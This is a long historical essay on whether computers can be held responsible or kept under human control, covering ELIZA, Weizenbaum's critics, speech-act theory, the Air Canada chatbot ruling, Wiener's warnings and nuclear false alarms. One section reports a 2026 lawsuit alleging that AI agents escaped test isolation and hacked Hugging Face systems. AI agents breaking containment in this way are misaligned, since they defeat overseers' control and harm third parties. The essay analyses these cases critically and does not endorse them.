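Weizenbaum had helped to automate offices himself. In the 1950s he worked at General Electric on ERMA, a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America, and in 1963 he moved to MIT. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), a study of his best-known program, traces the program's origins to a five-in-a-row game that he described in 1962. Weizenbaum openly acknowledged that the game looked cleverer than it was. He wrote that the author of such a program sets out to fool people, and he suggested measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

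ELIZA grew out of that game. The program took its subject matter from a separate script. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum picked a therapist because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world" without seeming stupid. If a client mentions a sister's wedding and the therapist replies, "Tell me more about your sister," the client assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

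The program produced each reply in four steps:

1. It scanned the user's sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a dictionary of keywords.
2. If it found several keywords, it used the one with the highest rank.
3. A rule attached to that keyword split the sentence into pieces.
4. Another rule built a reply, often by putting some of the pieces into a stock phrase.

In the sentence "I think everybody laughs at me," both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have somebody specific in mind. The program could therefore respond with a question about who in particular the user was thinking of. The question is quite shrewd, but the insight behind it was Weizenbaum's, and the program contained nothing about laughter or being laughed at.

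People quickly became attached to DOCTOR and typed intimate things to it as if to a person. This startled Weizenbaum, who wrote that he had not realised that a few minutes with a fairly simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Other writers later coined the term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to credit computers with understanding.

"Delusional" may be too strong. Berry quotes Nick Montfort, who points out that Weizenbaum's version printed its conversations on paper. He adds that a session with a printed record, like a diary, may feel different from words passing over a screen. People confide in diaries without thinking the diary understands them. Weizenbaum relied on what he had seen and heard around him, which isn't enough to tell how many users really thought the program understood them. But his later argument depends only on people accepting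 a program in a role that seems to call for understanding, and some plainly did.

### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation in which the answer follows from facts and a rule, so a program can do it. Choosing takes judgment, which draws on a person's values and experience. He could therefore accept Moor's claim that a checkers program makes decisions while denying that it chooses its moves. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), an essay on the distinction, quotes him refusing the word "judgment" for what a computer does, which he called "a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome.

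Weizenbaum's main examples were the judge and the psychiatrist. He accepted that a computer could produce a verdict or a diagnosis, and that some of its answers might even be correct, but they would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Even if a program gave every defendant the sentence that a wise judge would have given, Weizenbaum would still object, because the sentences would have been calculated by something with no understanding of what prison is like.

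The remark about coins suggests a difficulty, because people do sometimes accept decisions that rest on no reasons. Courts pick jurors by lot, and governments have drafted soldiers by lottery, because chance is impartial. An inhuman basis therefore isn't enough to rule a decision out, and Weizenbaum needs the further claim that judging and healing take wisdom. He made that claim, but qualified it by writing that since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" leaves open the possibility that a wise computer could one day sit as a judge, but his statement on the same page that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on unacceptable bases rules it out. Most of what he wrote elsewhere supports the second position.

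In 1972 Weizenbaum complained that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left nobody to argue with and no ground on which to argue. He didn't think computers had started this, and quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark that the officials who ran the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". He also had personal reasons to be wary of clever people who don't ask what their work is for. He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13, and he later said that what he knew of German academics under Hitler made it impossible to sit by and watch MIT behave in the same way.

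Mowshowitz (1977), a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, had much the same worry. In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, he recalls officials telling the American public during the war that foreign policy was too complex for ordinary citizens, which turned a dispute about ends into one about means. He thought that computer systems for managers extended this habit by taking an organisation's goals as given and concentrating on the best way to reach them, so managers had fewer occasions to ask whether the goals were any good. If he was right, responsibility had begun to decline long before most offices had a computer, and removing the computer would not restore it.

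### The replies of 1976

Researchers in artificial intelligence responded to Weizenbaum's book within weeks, some of them angrily. Ben Kuipers, who worked in the field at MIT, was kinder than most. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), he wrote that the book raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations".

Bruce Buchanan, one of the Stanford researchers behind MYCIN, tried to extract an argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, admits to some misgivings about squeezing 280 pages into a few lines, and then gives three propositions:

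1. It is wrong to cause anyone to treat people as less than "whole persons".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever parts of human experience no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

Buchanan mainly doubted the opening premise, which is harder to apply than it looks. In an election, we want officials to treat voters as anonymous units. A tax office that treated each taxpayer as a whole person would be intrusive and probably unfair. He also warned that, taken to the extreme, the argument makes the worst human decision maker preferable to the best program there will ever be.

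Buchanan thought it more credible that programs are dangerous in the hands of poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. A program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. Buchanan thus replaced Weizenbaum's ban with the design problem of how a program can give managers enough information to accept responsibility for its output.

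That question is useful for MYCIN, which advised a physician who then treated the patient. It is less useful for psychotherapy. Weizenbaum objected to patients confiding in a machine, and they would still be doing so even if a psychiatrist had approved every line of a therapy program's output in advance.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who also worked with computers at Stanford, conceded more than Buchanan did. In a review sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) accepted that compassion and judgment need a lifetime's experience of being human, including having "shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would gain this experience, and he spoke of a "human responsibility for moral decisions". But he accused Weizenbaum of "out-and-out obscurantism" for treating the human brain as something nobody could ever really understand. He argued that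 some problems were too complex for programs that people wrote out in detail, so programs would have to grow beyond their original design. He wanted such a program treated as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", rather than trusted because its designers were clever, and he thought politics should work in much the same way.

Lederberg also disputed the lesson that Weizenbaum drew from Nazi Germany. Weizenbaum feared that a mechanical picture of human beings would make it easier to treat them as mere machines. Lederberg countered that the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had firmly believed in a special life force and merely claimed a larger share of it for their own people. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what to do with the judge, because Lederberg never says which decisions are the moral ones that humans must keep and which ones a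 program may make once experience has validated it.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran Stanford's laboratory for it, circulated a draft review that connected the style and politics of Weizenbaum's book with the "new left". In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) compares this label to "pinko" and "commie". He also corrects McCarthy's account of his views, saying he had never claimed that computers can't reason as powerfully as people and saw no way to put a limit on their intelligence. He argues that a computer gets its knowledge through a different life from ours, so its intelligence must remain alien over a certain range of human affairs.

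McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, written two days later, agrees to drop the "new left" sentence unless he can find a clearer way to put it. He answers the point about alien intelligence with the example of people who are deaf, dumb and blind, whose view of the world turns out surprisingly similar to other people's even though their experience differs enormously. The example is clever but not close, because a deaf and blind child still has a body, gets hungry and grows up in a family, and these may be the experiences that matter for understanding a defendant or a patient.

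They also argued about the word "cure". McCarthy saw nothing wrong with therapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did in the process. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure anyone, since it destroys essential parts of the personality. The distinction matters because doctors can look for harm if it counts as part of the result. McCarthy's proposed question for a public debate assumed the usual medical precautions for testing both efficacy and side effects. He knew of no therapy program he would support, however, and thought work on one was premature.

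Weizenbaum replied that a trial was the wrong place to look for the harm. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. He compared them with the patients of surgeons, who must keep a psychological distance in order to cut, and many of whom end up seeing everyone as something to cut and sew. But he also thought that therapy by machine would change how people in general see themselves, and that this change would be too harmful to human culture to accept. No trial on patients could detect that harm, because it would affect everybody, including people who never used the program. He called this a belief and offered little evidence for it. McCarthy could fairly have asked what would count as evidence, and how anyone could discover that the belief was wrong.

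The comparison with surgeons also causes him some trouble, because it shows that a human professional can treat patients as objects too. Weizenbaum had an answer by 1983, when he reviewed a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in The New York Review of Books. They cited English studies in which many patients were more comfortable and candid with a computer terminal than with a physician, who seemed to disapprove of them. Weizenbaum accepted this but wanted to know what was wrong with doctors, or their working conditions, that made patients less comfortable with them than with a machine. He thought using the machine would let everyone avoid finding out. This is a better argument than the one about culture, because a hospital can check whether it has stopped trying to improve its doctors since it bought the terminals.

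McCarthy and Buchanan complained that Weizenbaum gave researchers no usable rule. McCarthy wanted a definition of "obscenity", Weizenbaum's word for certain projects, and asked how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding one. Weizenbaum advised researchers to say no when their "inner voice" objects, and Buchanan replied that nobody else can hear that voice. Buchanan particularly objected to Weizenbaum questioning whether scientists need to give any reason for stopping dangerous research, since the public can't make informed decisions without reasons. Weizenbaum's position was weak here because he had objected to computers on the grounds that nobody could challenge their output, and an unexplained act of conscience is just as hard to challenge.

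### What a speaker takes on

Winograd and Flores based their argument on a theory of speech acts, which treats speaking as a way of doing things, rather than on conscience. Winograd traces the theory to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some sentences to do something rather than to describe it, as when an employer hires someone by saying "You're hired" in the right circumstances. John Searle extended the idea beyond these special cases, and Jürgen Habermas argued that even a plain statement of fact has its force because the speaker offers to back it up if a listener relies on it. Winograd and Flores called this obligation a commitment. Somebody who promises to come must come or explain why not, and somebody who says a bridge is safe must be ready to support that claim.

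Flores brought this idea to his work with Winograd. He had come to Stanford after his release from prison in Chile, and Winograd credited him with a politician's sense of how closely language and action are connected. Winograd explained the idea in a 1983 Le Monde interview, *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot*. He said that a person who says "I will come tomorrow" changes the situation by saying it, but that a computer is not qualified to act on its word because it isn't a member of our society.

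McCarthy got hold of a translation and filled it with bracketed objections. Beside the passage on promises he wrote that a computer might nevertheless be capable of keeping them, then corrected himself with mock humility: "Sorry, capable of doing what it said it would do." In effect, he conceded Winograd's distinction between keeping a promise and merely doing what one said one would do. A railway timetable on a good line is nearly always right about when a train will arrive, but when the train doesn't come, passengers complain to the railway, which owes them an explanation and sometimes their money back. A program could likewise be more reliable than any person who makes promises and still not be something that can owe anyone an explanation.

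It is less clear that the difference is permanent. Winograd's reason was that a computer does not belong to society, but other people grant that membership, as Moor said they grant the power to decide. Companies are not human beings either, but they sign contracts and courts hold them to what they sign. Winograd could answer that people act for the company, and that it has money and a reputation to lose. That answer is fair for 1983, but it makes the argument depend on how we have arranged society rather than on what computers are made of.

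The interviewer also asked whether computers would take over decision-making. Winograd thought that a person could let a computer do all the work but, having programmed it, would in the end "be responsible for all the decisions". McCarthy asked in a note, "How about the person who hired the programmer?"

Winograd's later chapter on expert systems shows why this was a good question. People who put rules into a knowledge base cannot be committed to the consequences in situations they can't foresee, and people who use the program cannot be committed to how someone else worded the rules or how the program combined them. "The result belongs to no one," he concludes. Suppose a hospital's program recommends penicillin for a patient with a rare condition that makes it dangerous, and no rule mentions the condition. The specialist who supplied the rules can truthfully say that they never imagined this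 patient, and the doctor who followed the advice can truthfully say that they never saw the rules. The interview had assumed that one person both wrote the program and accepted its decisions, but expert systems divided those jobs between different people.

Dividing a job doesn't always remove responsibility, however. Doctors prescribe drugs whose chemistry they can't explain, and we still hold them responsible for the prescription and the manufacturer responsible for the drug. This works partly because the manufacturer has tested the drug on a specified kind of patient and warned against giving it to others. Winograd thought nobody could do this for a large set of rules, because the trouble came from combinations that nobody had anticipated. His claim that nobody is responsible for the result is therefore strongest for programs whose limits nobody knows, and fairly weak for programs with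 a narrow, well-tested use.

Winograd wanted programs to advise people rather than give them orders. A program that prints "Give the patient penicillin" or "fire the missiles now" leaves little room for interpretation. He preferred the approach of the developers of CADUCEUS, the diagnostic program with 6,500 rules, who were converting it into an advisory system called Quick Medical Reference. It would be a sort of automated textbook, suggesting possibilities a doctor might have missed and giving the grounds for them. He also described a study by Robert Howard of World Bank staff who took computers abroad to evaluate loan applications. They could change an assumption in front of the borrower and see what followed. Discussion shifted from the final numbers to the assumptions behind them, and sometimes the bankers changed their own assumptions. Winograd's ideal system would also record who had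 written each piece of knowledge and in what context, so that users knew where to go for clarification.

### The Coordinator

Winograd and Flores also had a product based on the theory, a program called The Coordinator for sending messages within an organisation. Winograd (1987) describes it in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. Ordinary electronic mail treats a message as text, but The Coordinator also kept track of what the message committed people to.

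The program used a pattern that Winograd and Flores called a conversation for action. Suppose a manager sends an engineer a message, labelled as a request, asking for a cost estimate by Friday. The engineer can promise it, decline, or propose different terms, such as Tuesday. If the manager agrees to Tuesday, the program records an open commitment with that date. The engineer later reports that the estimate is ready, and the conversation is complete when the manager accepts it, because neither is then waiting for the other to act. People labelled their own messages, and the program only tracked the commitments. Because it did not have to process the meaning of the messages, it avoided nearly all the problems Winograd had found in language programs.

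Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, argued in her 1993 conference paper *Do Categories Have Politics?* that building software on speech act theory carries with it "an agenda of discipline and control" over the members of an organisation. She concentrated on the categories. Someone who must label each remark as a request or a promise has to declare an intention that ordinary talk can leave open, and the system keeps a record of it. She called this "intention-accounting".

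Winograd (1994) accepted the comparison with accounting and defended it. He replied that Suchman's fear rested on a misunderstanding, because The Coordinator was never a complete model of how people behave. It provided a structure for communicating and keeping records, as accounting procedures do. He argued that people who share an office can clear up a vague remark in person, but members of a large organisation spread over many places can't routinely do so, and need some uniformity to cooperate at all. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, restated the premise behind her criticism, that people who design such systems are also designing life in the organisations that use them.

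Winograd is right that organisations need records, but his comparison also supports Suchman's argument, since companies keep accounts partly to control their employees. An engineer whose manager asks for an estimate by Friday may not feel free to pick "decline". If he promises it and is late, the system shows that he broke his word about a date he never thought possible. The Coordinator avoids the problem of a result that belongs to no one by attaching a name to every commitment, but the record doesn't show whether the person meant it.

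### An airline's chatbot and a laboratory's agents

If treating a machine as a speaker hides who is answerable, we should expect trouble when a company's machine says something false. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes such a case. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in Ontario in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights at full fare, applied within a week of the first booking, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay.

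Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

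Rivers's decision is consistent with what Winograd and Flores said about machines, but not with the consequences they drew. He did not treat the chatbot as a speaker who had made a promise. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means, roughly, that a business carelessly told a customer something untrue and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada was careless because it had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal needed only one paragraph to decide who was responsible for the chatbot's words, but the case was easy. The airline had put the chatbot there to answer customers, and its own website showed that the answer was wrong.

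California's suit against OpenAI is a harder case, because nobody at the company asked for what its machines did. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged that experimental models got around the controls meant to isolate them during security tests and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

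Bonta's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, not the agents, and alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It asks for court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation and the surrender of any resulting profits. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the response of Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for the company. He said that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports that had followed the incident, but did not make Air Canada's argument in those remarks.

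The dispute may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Winograd said that a result belongs to no one because the people who write the rules can't foresee each situation. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices. Both could be right. A developer may have no idea which company an agent will break into, or how, and still know quite well that agents in a badly isolated test might break into something. If the court accepts that, failing to predict the particular act will be a poor excuse. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

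Both cases are about legal liability, which a legislature or a court can assign to whomever it likes, including a company that meant no harm. Winograd had said that by commitment he meant something more general than legal accountability, and Weizenbaum feared that people would stop feeling that a decision was theirs. Liability can work against this, since a company that expects to pay has a reason to put someone in charge of checking. But an airline whose chatbot answers customers all day could also treat an occasional $812 as a running cost and change nothing.

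Neither case measures what anyone felt, but the emails between Moffatt and Air Canada seem close to what the critics had in mind. An employee read the chatbot's answer, agreed that it was misleading, made a note so that the airline could update the chatbot, and left the passenger without a refund. This is only one complaint, and clerks also refused refunds before there were chatbots. The decision doesn't identify anyone who wrote the chatbot's answer or was responsible for checking it, and Moffatt didn't have to find such a person to win.

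## The argument that people cannot check or stop the machine in time

Norbert Wiener thought a machine might do its damage before anybody had worked out what it was doing. He thought such a machine could be dangerous even if it understood language as well as anyone does and its owner accepted responsibility for everything it did. In the 1980s, computer scientists used much the same argument against giving computers control of nuclear weapons, because people would have only minutes to object.

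### Wiener's 1960 paper

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may understand a machine too late to control it. He wanted to dispel the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody has put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if a machine finishes a job in a minute and its operators need a month to find out how, their criticism may be entirely correct and still come too late to help. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before having time to react.

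One reason people's understanding falls behind the machine is that the machine learns. Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers programs, such as Arthur Samuel's, which adjusted their own weights as they gained experience. Tricks that used to beat them might then fail. Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs played markedly better than the people who had programmed them. The programmer had chosen which features of the board to count, but both the tactics and the weights could surprise him. Wiener concluded that the program had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

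He expected armed forces to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because the number it would need would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rule but destroys the country.

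An off switch would not be enough to prevent this, because people also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

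The factory is an odd example for an argument about speed, because six months is more than enough time to count the bottles. But it shows that a slow machine can also be dangerous if nobody checks the right figures.

Wiener illustrated his last step, about purposes, with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to be certain that the goal we give it is what we actually want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This step depends partly on what machines understand, since a machine with a good grasp of language would know that the father wanted his son alive. The step about time does not, because a machine could know exactly what its owner meant, misread a sensor, and do the wrong thing before he could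 object.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose own program was some of Wiener's best evidence, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

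Samuel was right that his program had no will. Wiener had rather invited that reply by comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and by writing that the machine takeover foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming "nearer and nearer". But a machine can do harm without a will, as the bottle factory does when it ruins its owner. Samuel also conceded most of what Wiener's argument needed when he wrote of "subsidiary intentions". The weights in the checkers program followed from Samuel's rules, but he could not have said what they would be until the program had played its games. Mathematicians are often surprised in the same way by theorems that follow from their axioms.

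Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and holds that some perplexing problems should "in all justice" go to machines. Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see how little they were justified. He wrote that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

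The complaint about blame is fair, since it keeps responsibility with the people who write and use the program, but Wiener had the stronger argument about control. The historical record supports Samuel less than he thought. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had caused no disaster of the kind Wiener feared, but very few of them learned anything, and none could launch a missile without a person. Samuel's account also fits recent learning systems awkwardly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. They may have been following subsidiary intentions derived from the test, but saying so would not have helped anyone predict or stop the attack.

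### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum thought that large programs were already hard to follow, even without the learning that Wiener thought made machines hard to follow. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described how a team writes the first version of such a program and other people extend and patch it for years. By the time an organisation depends on it, most of the original programmers have left, and no person or small group can explain how the whole program works. Nobody knows for certain what criteria it uses to make decisions, and nobody dares to change them much, because a substantial change might bring down the system. Weizenbaum believed that Wiener's warning had already come true.

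David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) why this happens even to competent programmers. Most traditional engineering, he pointed out, relies on continuous functions, in which a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. An engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can therefore rule out surprises. Software gives no such assurance, because a program can be in an enormous number of distinct states, and one altered digit may change its behavior completely. Computer circuits also have many states, but they consist largely of copies of small parts that engineers can test exhaustively, and programs seldom have this repetitive structure.

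Parnas wrote that most programmers work by imagining what the computer will do first, what it will do next, and so on. This works for a short program, but in a long one, with many ways to reach each point, the programmer eventually forgets something. Companies test and patch the program, and release it when new errors turn up at a rate management finds acceptable.

It's less clear that anyone has to understand the whole of a system to control it. Nobody understands the whole of a large hospital, but people still notice when it sends the wrong patient home, because they have another way of knowing who the patient is and enough time to check. The American missile warning system also gave its operators another way to check its warnings and enough time to do so, though not much.

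### Three minutes and twelve seconds

According to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), a land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites could detect the burning engine within seconds, computers needed a few minutes to process the data, and radar could confirm the missile about halfway through its flight. A missile from a submarine near the coast would have arrived much sooner. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, was told one night that the system had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but Odom said it made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

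Two US senators investigated the false warnings at the request of their committee's chairman. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that officers assessed each suspicious signal in a conference by telephone. They held 78 of these in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, for signals that might have meant a threat to North America. If the doubt remained, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people. The third level would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever called one. The second level had met four times since the start of 1979:

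| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up a falling rocket body and reported a submarine missile |
| 9 November 1979 | Data simulating a mass attack got into a live computer |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four missiles in training, and one seemed at first as if it might be heading for the United States |
| 3 June 1980 | A chip failed in a communications computer |

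The November alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighter aircraft took off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to call Carter when he learned that the attack wasn't real.

The senators' account of the June alert is the most detailed. In the middle of the night, a screen at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles approaching, launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet mainland. After that, a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines. Meanwhile NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that was supposedly sending these warnings, had no sign of an attack.

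The officers soon decided that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. According to Borning, the alert was cancelled after three minutes and twelve seconds. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its orders were part of a procedure already running.

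The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The system had none of the usual checks for transmission errors. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to everyone else, a problem very close to Wiener's ataxia. Three days later, staff ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The General Accounting Office (GAO) told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents, and that the eventual repairs to the chip, test procedures and facilities had cost over $16 million.

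Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been in any way close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step. Borning agreed that nobody was near to launching missiles. Government auditors sounded more worried in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), which describes the false warnings as having "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments can be true, because an alert can start a crisis without a launch if the other side sees bombers preparing for take-off and begins preparing its own.

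These incidents are good evidence for keeping a person in the loop, at least in a system like this one. They also show that the officers depended on having data straight from the sensors, a few minutes, and a time of low international tension. Borning doubted that they would have dismissed the warning so readily during a war scare. He described a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on exercise.

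Some strategists nevertheless wanted to shorten the time further. Under a policy called launch-on-warning, a country fires its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's missiles can destroy them in their silos. The case for it is that an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. But the country could also fire its missiles in response to a false warning like the one a faulty 46-cent chip had produced.

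### Another moonrise

Better chips and test procedures could prevent a repeat of June 1980, but they would not have prevented the false alarm of 5 October 1960, because nothing had broken. A new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon and reported it as a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9 percent in Borning's account. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

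In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether a mathematical proof could have prevented the mistake. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The Pentagon was then spending millions on program verification, which aims to prove programs correct. Such a proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy a specification, which is a formal description of what the program should do.

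Smith's example is a program that splits a number $C$ into two factors. The specification asks for numbers $A$ and $B$ such that

$$A \times B = C$$

A programmer writes a program to factor numbers, proves that it meets its specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the specification didn't exclude 1. The programmer rules out 1 and proves the new version correct, but this one may return −1 and −14. The proof can show only that two descriptions, the specification and the program, agree with each other. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness".

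The more serious problem is that both descriptions rest on the same model of the world, and any usable model leaves things out. The Thule system's designers assumed in their model of the sky that strong radar echoes came from missiles. Had they written a specification, they would have left the moon out of that too, and a program flawlessly proved to meet it would still have mistaken the moon for an attack. Simulations have the same weakness, because they test a program against a model that somebody has written. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety whom egdaylight quotes, said more bluntly much later that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

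Verifiers could handle programs of a few hundred lines in 1985 and can now handle far larger ones, but Smith's argument would apply even to a perfect proof of a program of any size. A better answer to him is that designers learn from experience. Once the moon has caused one false alarm, they can add it to the model, and after a system has been in use for years they will have seen most of the common surprises. Smith accepted this, and thought experience was the main reason people trust programs at all. Learning this way works for traffic lights, which he had seen change too soon for a slow tractor, but it is a poor method for a system whose first serious mistake could start a nuclear war.

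Smith thought that people reason from incomplete models too, and he wrote that a person who had to decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe should make us just as uneasy as a computer would. The officers who dealt with the Thule alarm knew something that was not in the radar's model and had time to bring it up. Smith therefore suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. This seems a better conclusion than insisting that a human decide, since it applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

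### Parnas resigns

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a computer-run system of sensors and weapons to shoot down missiles in flight. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reports that the programme paid nine scientists $1,000 a day to advise on the computing. One of them, Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985. He did not object to military work and said his reasons were purely technical.

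Some of the difficulties came from the battle itself. The software would have to recognise warheads and decoys whose behaviour nobody could know beforehand, using a network that the enemy was destroying. It would have to meet strict deadlines without a reliable estimate of its heaviest load. The war would be too short for people to intervene much, and far too short for them to repair the program.

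Parnas gave most weight to testing. Armed forces made their software reliable by using it and fixing the faults they found. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Nobody could do this for a system whose first realistic trial would be a nuclear attack. He wrote, "We will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

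He didn't expect artificial intelligence to help. Expert systems copied the rules of human specialists, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. He also thought that adding a rule whenever the old ones failed produced programs whose behaviour nobody could predict. Winograd made a similar complaint about combinations of rules.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which Winograd helped found and later led, took up these arguments. Smith, a member, borrowed from Winograd the idea of a "systematic domain", an area such as warehouse inventories where people have already settled which objects and relationships matter. He did not think conflict between nations was such a domain. Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman wrote the organisation's assessment, published in *Cybernetic* (1985), of Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's plan to develop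 artificial intelligence for military use. The organisation also set up a debate in 1985 between supporters and critics of the missile shield. Bowyer (2002) later built a teaching module on safety-critical software around the talks that Parnas and Charles Seitz, a supporter of the shield, gave there.

### The programme's defenders

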